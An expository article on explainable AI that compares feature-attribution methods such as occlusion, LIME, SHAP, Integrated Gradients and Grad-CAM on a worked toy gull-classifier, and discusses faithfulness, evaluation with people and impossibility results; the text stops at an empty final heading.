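# Kinds of explanation in explainable AI and how they are judged against human concepts

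## What an explanation of a model is, and three ways to judge one

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a trained model gave the output it did. The field exists because training sets a modern model's rules automatically from example data, and the model often works well without even its developers knowing how.

Not every system needs explaining. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that people can trust a system without an explanation when its mistakes do little harm or when long use has tested it well, and gives postal code sorting as an example. On this account, a system needs explaining when its designers could not write down everything they wanted, which the paper calls incompleteness. For instance, a bank may want a fair lending model but be unable to list in advance every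 way a model could be unfair. Somebody then has to examine how the model decides as well as what it decides.

### Models, layers and activations

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input and returns an output, which may be a class ("gull") or a score. Each part of the input is called an input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a sentence or a column in a table about loan applicants. Training sets the weights. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training a neural network as a repeated cycle of running a batch of labelled examples through the network, measuring how far its predictions are from the labels, and adjusting every weight slightly up or down to reduce the error.

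A neural network is made of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a worked example from Google, a neuron with three input features computes −2.0, which the function turns into 0.12 before it goes to the next layer. The numbers that a layer produces for one input are called its activations. The last layer produces the output. For a yes-or-no question, the threshold at which a score counts as a yes is chosen by a person, not learned in training.

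Anyone who holds a model's weights can repeat every step of its computation. But Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* notes that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which no human could follow. A full printout of them would be perfectly accurate but wouldn't help a reader. An explanation has to be shorter, so it has to leave things out.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

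A model can give correct outputs for the wrong reasons. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse of the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect similar cases from machine learning. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another recognised wolves by the snow. A pneumonia detector used markers that differed between hospitals, which worked because pneumonia rates differed between them too. Ordinary testing tends to miss these shortcuts because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and carry the same tags and markers. Hiding the part of the image that should matter can reveal them. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026),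 a study of clinical speech data, describes how researchers covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that certain COVID-19 classifiers did as well as before.

The Waterbirds dataset, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, can be used to measure the problem. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), gulls count as waterbirds, and in the training data 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test data, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a standard classifier on these images. It classified 93.6% of the test images correctly overall, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four pairings of bird and background. When they left the rare pairings out of training, accuracy on the worst pairing fell to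 33.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. General-purpose models not trained on the dataset also did poorly on their worst pairings. CLIP, which matches images to text, scored 31.5%, and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, scored 70.6% even when instructed to ignore the background. Some of those errors may have other causes, such as confusion over which species count as waterbirds.

### A toy gull model

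A model small enough to write on one line makes it possible to compare methods by hand. Let it take three yes/no input features from a photograph of a bird, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: a water background *w*, a hooked beak *b* and a grey back *g*. Its gull score is

f = 0.5w + 0.3b + 0.2bg

and its decision is "gull" when f is at least 0.7. The last term multiplies *b* by *g*, so a grey back adds 0.2 to the score beside a hooked beak and nothing without one. There are only eight possible inputs.

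| w (water) | b (hooked beak) | g (grey back) | Score f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not gull |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | not gull |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | not gull |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | not gull |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | not gull |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | not gull |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | gull |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | gull |

For a gull at sea with everything in view, the input is (1,1,1), the score is 1 and the decision is correct. The same gull on a lawn scores 0.5, so the model rejects it. A cormorant on the water, with its hooked beak and dark back, scores 0.8, so the model classifies it as a gull. The model is a miniature of the Waterbirds classifier, but unlike any real network, it is fully written out here, so an explanation can be checked directly against it.

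### The kinds of explanation

Some explanations concern a single output, such as why a bank's model turned down one applicant. Others describe the whole model, such as which input features generally matter to its decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these local and global. They suggest that someone who needs a decision justified wants a local explanation, while someone looking for bias or scientific patterns wants a global one. An explanation can also fall between the two and cover one class of inputs. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes animal experts in a nature reserve who want to know which shared traits of a bird species a recognition model relies on.

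Explanations also differ in whether they are computed after training or built into the model. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a trained model, often by changing the input and observing how the output changes. The alternative is to train only models that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a formula with few terms. Such a model is called interpretable by design because its own computation is supposed to serve as the explanation. The boundary is not sharp, and *Methods Overview* points out that a regression with hundreds of input features is hardly readable as a whole, though each coefficient still is. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weights the parts of its input. Many researchers treated those weights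 as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

An explanation of a model describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. Several models can fit the same data about equally well and still lead to different interpretations.

Explanations also differ in form. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists feature importances, counterfactuals, rules, examples and concepts. For a photograph of a bird, feature importances are an attribution, a list of scores for how much each pixel contributed to the model's output. SHAP and the gradient methods are the best-known ways to compute one. A counterfactual is a slightly changed version of the photograph that the model labels differently. Rules are if-then statements. An explanation by example shows other photographs that resemble this one or that influenced the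 model in training, and an explanation by concepts reports how much something like "hooked beak" mattered inside the network. Two other forms are latents and written text. Latents are the units of a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. Somebody still has to work out what each unit stands for. A language model can supply written text explaining its own answers.

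An explanation's form limits what it can be compared with. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and observe that a prototype, a typical example shown whole, can hold much more information than one input feature. Three prototypes and three input features are therefore not equally simple.

### Faithfulness, understanding and human concepts

An explanation can be good in three separate respects. It can be faithful, meaning it accurately reflects what drives the model's output. It can help people understand the model, so that they predict its behaviour better or notice its mistakes. And its terms can match human concepts, the properties people name and recognise, such as "striped".

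Jacovi and Goldberg mainly argue that researchers keep confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. The gull model shows how the two can differ. Asked why the photograph (1,1,1) shows a gull, a birdwatcher would mention the beak and the back. As an explanation of the model, that answer is highly plausible but unfaithful, because it omits the water, without which the model would not have classified the photograph as a gull. A faithful explanation has to include the water, which will seem odd to the birdwatcher but is useful because it shows the model's owner what needs fixing.

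This confusion can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending with an explanation and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A similar problem arises in lending law. American creditors who refuse a loan must give the applicant their principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that an unfaithful notice could cite something innocuous when the refusal was based on a protected characteristic.

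Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people perform better with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used. The printout of a million multiplications, by contrast, is faithful but useless to them.

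Faithfulness is also hard to pin down by itself. The arithmetic is open to inspection, but a "reasoning process" at a level people could read is not, and researchers fall back on proxies that, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets a minimum condition: the check must be able to refute the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests of their day:

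- Two models make the same predictions only if they arrive at them in the same way. A method that explains such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model treats similar inputs with similar outputs alike, so their explanations should be alike too.
- The parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which is what would entitle anyone to give each part its own score.

None of these assumptions holds in general. Two programs can multiply numbers by different procedures and always give the same answer, and the gull model breaks the independence assumption with its *bg* term. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumptions. They also think a strict verdict of faithful or unfaithful is unproductive, because an explanation that simplifies a model will be wrong on some input, and a determined critic will find it. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models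 and tasks, and on which inputs.

Even a graded answer depends on how one reads the explanation. For example, a film review might contain both "superb" and "wonderful", either of which is enough for the model to call it positive, while the explanation highlights only "superb". The explanation is right if highlighting a word means that the word is enough for the verdict, but wrong if it means that the verdict depends on the word, since the model would still call the review positive without "superb". Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures based on different readings can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the explanation's purpose must determine which reading to use.

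An explanation can also be judged by whether it matches human concepts, that is, whether its units are ones that people have. Experimenters usually test this against human annotations, and the comparison is easily mistaken for one about whether the explanation matches people's reasons. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a benchmark, HateExplain, whose annotators highlight the parts of a text that justify their own judgement of it; closeness to these highlights measures plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that ambiguous tasks allow several valid explanations, so a single human answer is a poor standard. The question about concepts is narrower. "Water background" is a human concept, although no birdwatcher would give it as a reason. There is no guarantee that a real network's decisions translate into human concepts, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg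 note, nobody has labels showing which of them do. The answer may also vary with the reader. To use Doshi-Velez and Kim's example, a clinician groups autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, and a layperson may not.

### Who takes part in the evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels, by the people involved and the task they do. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and the experimenter checks whether they make fewer errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim think the fair comparison is with explanations written by other humans. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence of usefulness and costs the most.

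Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that laypeople can do. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change. Predicting the output comes closer to measuring understanding than choosing between explanations does, because the choice measures plausibility.

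Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal property, such as how few terms a model contains, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly once experiments with people have shown that the proxy is a good one. The term has since broadened, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) applies it to tests of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects the model. A simple explanation can still be unfaithful, as when a short list of rules completely misdescribes a model.

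Researchers rarely test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could identify only 128, or 0.7%, that tested their explanations on humans. The true share is probably higher, because their search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts. An earlier survey they cite found a share of one in five among 300 papers from leading conferences. Even among these 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many did little more than ask participants whether the explanation seemed explainable, which is a question about plausibility.

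## Scoring the inputs: how feature attribution works

Attribution scores form a heat map over a photograph, or a short bar chart for a loan application. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main ones and conclude that none is free of assumptions, so two sound methods can give different scores for the same output. The worked examples below use the gull model to show where the differences come from. Each explains the model's output of 1 for the photograph (1,1,1) against its output of 0 for the baseline (0,0,0), unless another baseline is given. Attribution scores are listed in the order water, beak, back.

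### Occlusion

The simplest way to find out how much an input feature matters is to remove it and run the model again. Zeiler and Fergus did this to image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They slid a grey square over the picture and recorded the output at each position, because they wanted to know whether the classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. An input feature's score is the drop in output:

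φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with input feature i at its baseline value)

Removing either the water or the beak lowers the gull score from 1 to 0.5, and removing the grey back lowers it to 0.8. The occlusion scores for the water, beak and back are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. They add up to 1.2, although the photograph scores only 1 more than the baseline. The extra 0.2 comes from the interaction term 0.2*bg*, which becomes zero when either the beak or the back is missing, so occlusion counts it twice.

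Occlusion can also underestimate how much an input matters. In the film review with both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word changes nothing, so both score about zero, even though the prediction depends on them.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove many combinations of input features instead of one at a time. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), approximates the model near one input with a linear formula. It has five steps:

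1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random set of parts missing. For an image, this means greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy z by its closeness to the original x, with the formula π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
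5. Select at most K parts and fit a linear formula to the model's outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficients are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a shortcut similar to the copyright tag on the horse pictures.

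On the gull model, LIME's result depends on σ. If σ is very large, all eight versions of the photograph count equally and the fitted coefficients are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If σ is very small, almost all the weight falls on the original and the three versions with a single part missing, and the coefficients approach the occlusion scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Both are correct fits to the same model over different neighbourhoods, but neither is exact everywhere. For example, the equal-weight fit has a constant of −0.05, so it predicts 0.95 for the photograph instead of 1. With K set to 2, the explanation would leave out the grey back.

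A model's output may also change in such a nonlinear way near the input that no linear formula describes it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how far the formula's results are from the model's outputs on the altered copies, and showing the user that error along with the scores.

### Shapley values and the axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised his values in 1953 to divide the earnings of a group fairly among its members. In an attribution, the members are input features and the earnings are the model's output. The method needs a value function v(S), which gives the output when only the input features in the set S are present. Imagine the input features arriving one by one in random order. The Shapley value of an input feature is the average amount by which its arrival raises v:

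φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and d is the number of input features. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Three input features can be added in six orders. The water adds 0.5 in every order. The beak adds 0.3 if it is added before the grey back and 0.5 if it is added after. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so the beak's average is 0.4. The back adds nothing before the beak and 0.2 after it, so its average is 0.1. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 1.

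Shapley showed that his is the only rule that satisfies four axioms together:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- **Dummy:** an input feature that never changes the output scores zero.
- **Symmetry:** two interchangeable input features score the same.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

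The gull model shows how the axioms determine every score. Linearity allows each of the formula's three terms to be scored separately. Only the water affects 0.5*w*, so by dummy and completeness it receives the whole 0.5. The beak receives 0.3 from the second term for the same reason. In 0.2*bg*, the beak and the back are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal scores and completeness makes them 0.1 each. The totals are again 0.5 for the water, 0.4 for the beak and 0.1 for the back. Completeness and dummy are hard to object to. Symmetry divides the interaction equally because nothing in the model favours another split. A reader who sees 0.1 beside the grey back cannot tell from the score alone that the back's effect depends on the beak.

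Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these ideas together under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output with the same kind of formula:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ

Each z is 1 if a part of the input is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values give such a formula three properties. The formula matches the model's output on the input in question, and absent parts score zero. The scores are also consistent: if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that part's score does not fall. LIME's usual weights violate at least one of these properties.

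The proof led to a practical method, KernelSHAP. Like LIME, it fits a linear formula, but it weights a copy with k of its M parts present by (M − 1) / [C(M,k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M,k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of M. The weight is infinite for the full input and the empty one, so the formula must match the model exactly on both. In the gull model, each of the other six versions has a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns the Shapley values.

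Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every possible combination of input features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, KernelSHAP and similar methods use a sample of combinations, which adds random error. Ensembles of decision trees are an exception, because TreeSHAP can use the trees' structure to compute exact values quickly.

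### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Neural networks allow an approach that takes less computation. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as input feature i changes slightly, and a single backward pass computes it for every pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient of a class score to make heat maps of images. A common variant, gradient-times-input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value.

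The gradients of the gull model are 0.5 for the water, 0.3 + 0.2*g* for the beak and 0.2*b* for the back. At (1,1,1) they equal 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and multiplying them by the inputs, which are all 1, leaves them unchanged. These scores match the occlusion scores because the formula is a straight line in each input when the other two are fixed, so the slope equals the full drop from removing that input. The scores again sum to 1.2, which breaks completeness.

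Real networks are rarely linear, so a gradient can badly understate an input feature's effect. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1. The output rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but nearly all of the rise happens early. By x = 1 the curve is almost flat, which researchers call saturation. The gradient there is 0.034, so a gradient method would rate the model's only input as nearly irrelevant.

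Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline r to the input x and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

In practice a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path. In the saturation example, the result is the full 0.993. Completeness always holds, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives the difference between its values at the two ends.

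For the gull model, the path runs through the points (α,α,α). The beak's gradient there is 0.3 + 0.2α, which averages 0.4 as α goes from 0 to 1. The back's gradient is 0.2α, which averages 0.1, and the water's is always 0.5. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the water 0.5, the beak 0.4 and the back 0.1, the same as their Shapley values. The beak and the back share their interaction equally because they grow at the same rate along the path.

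| Method | Water | Beak | Back | Sum | The interaction of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | In full to beak and back |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | In full to beak and back |
| LIME, very small σ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | In full to beak and back |
| LIME, very large σ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Half to each |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Half to each |
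| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Half to each |

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can differ. Suppose the last term were 0.2*b*²*g*. Since *b* is always 0 or 1, the table of eight possible inputs would be unchanged, and so would the Shapley values. But Integrated Gradients would now give the beak 0.43 and the back 0.07, because it evaluates the formula at values such as *b* = 0.5, which never occur in real inputs.

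Later papers found counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients is the uniquely correct attribution method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a specified class of methods. One set consists of linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. Because the results are limited to that class, they don't rule out every alternative.

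### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations that records where in the image its pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM* (2016), compute a heat map from the channels of the last convolutional layer instead of from the pixels. They first give each channel k a weight, the average gradient of the class score f over the Z positions in its grid:

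αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

They then add up the channels Aᵏ, multiplied by their weights, and set negative totals to zero:

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose two channels have weights 0.8 and −0.3. Where their activations are 1 and 2, the heat map shows 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Where they are 0 and 2, the total is −0.6, so the map stays blank. Finally, the program stretches the grid to the size of the photograph. If the grid is 14 by 14 and the photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so a Grad-CAM map shows smooth blobs without fine detail.

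Grad-CAM does not satisfy completeness, so its values are not shares of the output. Averaging the gradients also loses information, since a channel may support the class in one corner of the image and count against it in another. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which avoids this loss but makes the maps somewhat less smooth.

### The choices behind a score

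A user has to choose which output to explain as well as which method to use. The gull model has a score and a decision, and the decision is "gull" exactly when the photograph has both water and a hooked beak. If the decision is coded as 1 for "gull" and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values are 0.5 for water, 0.5 for the hooked beak and 0 for the grey back, which affects the score but not the decision.

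Then somebody has to decide what it means for an input feature to be absent, since most models cannot run with a gap in the input. The examples so far replaced absent input features with zeros. SHAP programs more often fill the gap from a collection of data, and there are two ways to do so. The marginal value function (also called interventional) fills it with values from randomly chosen examples, whatever the present input features are. The conditional value function uses only examples that match the present input features. In symbols, where S̄ stands for the absent input features:

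marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal and conditional value functions agree when the input features are statistically independent, but can differ greatly otherwise. Suppose half the photographs in a collection have water, a hooked beak and a grey back, and the other half have none of them. The average score is 0.5, so the attributions for (1,1,1) must add up to the remaining 0.5. With the marginal value function, they are 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05, half of the earlier values. With the conditional one, they are about 0.17 each, because each feature in this collection determines the other two. The first feature added therefore contributes the whole 0.5, and each feature comes first equally often.

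The conditional version can even give credit to an input the model ignores. If a copyright tag always accompanied the other three and the model ignored it, the tag would still score 0.125, as much as the water, while the marginal version would give it zero. But the marginal version has to run the model on inputs that never occur in the collection, such as water without a hooked beak, and a trained network's output on such inputs may mean little. A dishonest developer can also exploit these inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment in which researchers built a model that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create, so the explanations looked harmless.

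Experts disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal version for almost all purposes because the conditional one mixes up association and causation. Aas and colleagues favour the conditional version in risk management because it avoids impossible inputs. For someone debugging a model, the copyright tag example is a strong argument for the marginal version, because a score for a feature the model never uses would misdirect the search. The name SHAP doesn't identify which version is meant, since Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version and then assume independence to make the calculation feasible, which turns it into the marginal one.

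The baseline matters just as much. If the gull model's baseline were (0,0,1), a grey back with no water and no hooked beak, the scores would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The back's score would fall from 0.1 to 0 because the back no longer differs from the baseline. In image work the usual baseline is a black picture, so Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, because the factor (xᵢ − rᵢ) is zero there. If a network recognised cormorants entirely by their black plumage, the heat map would still leave the plumage blank. Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline avoids this problem, but the scores are then relative to the blurred copy instead of a black picture.

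Even with a fixed baseline, the path affects how the total is split between features. Raising the beak from 0 to 1 and then the back gives the beak 0.3 and the back 0.2. Raising the back first gives the beak 0.5 and the back 0. The straight path gives the beak 0.4 and the back 0.1. All three paths satisfy completeness.

### How much the methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attributions. Of them, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They compared which input features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Hardly any of them compared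 the raw numbers, which they knew were on different scales.

The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. They measured agreement partly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the input features in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

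For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset on the risk of reoffending that has only seven input features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For a classifier of news texts, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

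Some of this disagreement follows from the formulas. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies a slope by a value or a distance, so it measures a different quantity. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if both methods used the same value function, baseline, path and way of altering the input. They advise checking that the methods explain the same output in the same units, then comparing these choices, then measuring the sampling error, and calling the disagreement real only if it remains after all three steps.

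In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it and gradient-times-input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, and could hide the surprising shortcuts that an explanation should expose. Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two tried to measure faithfulness. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people often choose a method out of habit.

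*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) makes the conflict visible by displaying TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores side by side for one random forest, a model made of many decision trees, along with rules extracted from the forest. Users treat a conflict as a reason to investigate. Three specialists who tried the system found that it helped them avoid trusting predictions too much, though the one without a background in explainable AI struggled to relate the rules to the scores.

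### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Users often read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither inference is safe in general for any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. As an example of the second inference, the paper cites a study of cancer trials whose authors concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

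The problem appears even in models with a single input x. Suppose the baseline is x = 0 and the input being explained is x = 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another's climbs from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the same score for both, f(1) − f(0) = 1, although a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score reflects the total change in output between the baseline and the input, but the user wants to know how the output changes close to the input.

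The general theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The input feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the small range the user is asking about. A black image or a typical training set usually meets this condition.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and consist of two straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

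A user now has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for example that raising an applicant's income helps or that it hurts, and has only the attribution to go on. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

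specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof works like the one-input example. For any behaviour near the input and any desired score, some model has that behaviour and that score, because its shape further from the input can be adjusted to produce the score.

This result concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. For the simple family of models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that at x = 1 and with suitable baselines the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show which way to change an input feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients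 were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image tests concerned single pixels, which few users would ask about individually.

Despite the theorem, all these methods recover a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, a task on which complete and linear methods can fail. Anyone who can run the model can also answer a specific question by testing it directly. For example, suppose the question is whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never report a false one. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number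 of input features, so this only works for narrow questions.

The theorem shows that attribution scores can correctly divide the difference between the output and the baseline output, yet need not reveal what would happen if an input feature changed a little. SHAP's scores divide this difference correctly, and the method satisfies completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey therefore summarise the theorem too broadly, as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties.

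*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a separate proof that no ranking of input features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they move together closely. The proof has been verified in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. A "complete" ranking here is one that puts every pair of features in order, which is different from satisfying the completeness axiom. Suppose income and savings nearly always rise together. A bank that trains its model twice may get one version that relies mostly on income and another, equally accurate, that relies mostly on savings. The ranking of these two features must then either change between versions or be wrong about one of them. The bank could avoid this conflict by ranking the two features as tied.

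### Reporting an attribution

Sarpong and Commey's survey covers 105 works published up to the end of 2024, so it is a better guide to established methods than to the newest ones. They consider attribution for large language models mostly unsolved because the output is a long text instead of one number, the right unit to score could be anything from part of a word to a whole document, and running such a model hundreds of times takes a lot of computation.

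Their practical proposal is a checklist of ten things to report with any attribution. Here it is for the gull model's Shapley values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1:

| What to report | Gull model |
|---|---|
| The model and the output explained | The formula f and its score, not its decision |
| What counts as an input feature, and any processing for display | Three yes/no inputs, scores shown with their signs |
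| The baseline | (0,0,0) |
| The value function or the way of altering inputs | Absent inputs become 0 |
| The path or the choice of combinations | All six orders of arrival |
| Axioms satisfied and broken | Completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity all hold |
| Approximation and random error | None |
| A check against a randomised model | None |
| A measure of faithfulness or stability | None |
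| Known weaknesses in this setting | The scores hide the interaction of beak and back |

The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. Most of it takes only a few lines of text to complete, and it would have resolved many of the conflicts in Krishna and colleagues' study before anyone had to choose between explanations. The two empty rows are harder to fill because they require experiments such as deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring input features and measure the effect.

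### What a score leaves out

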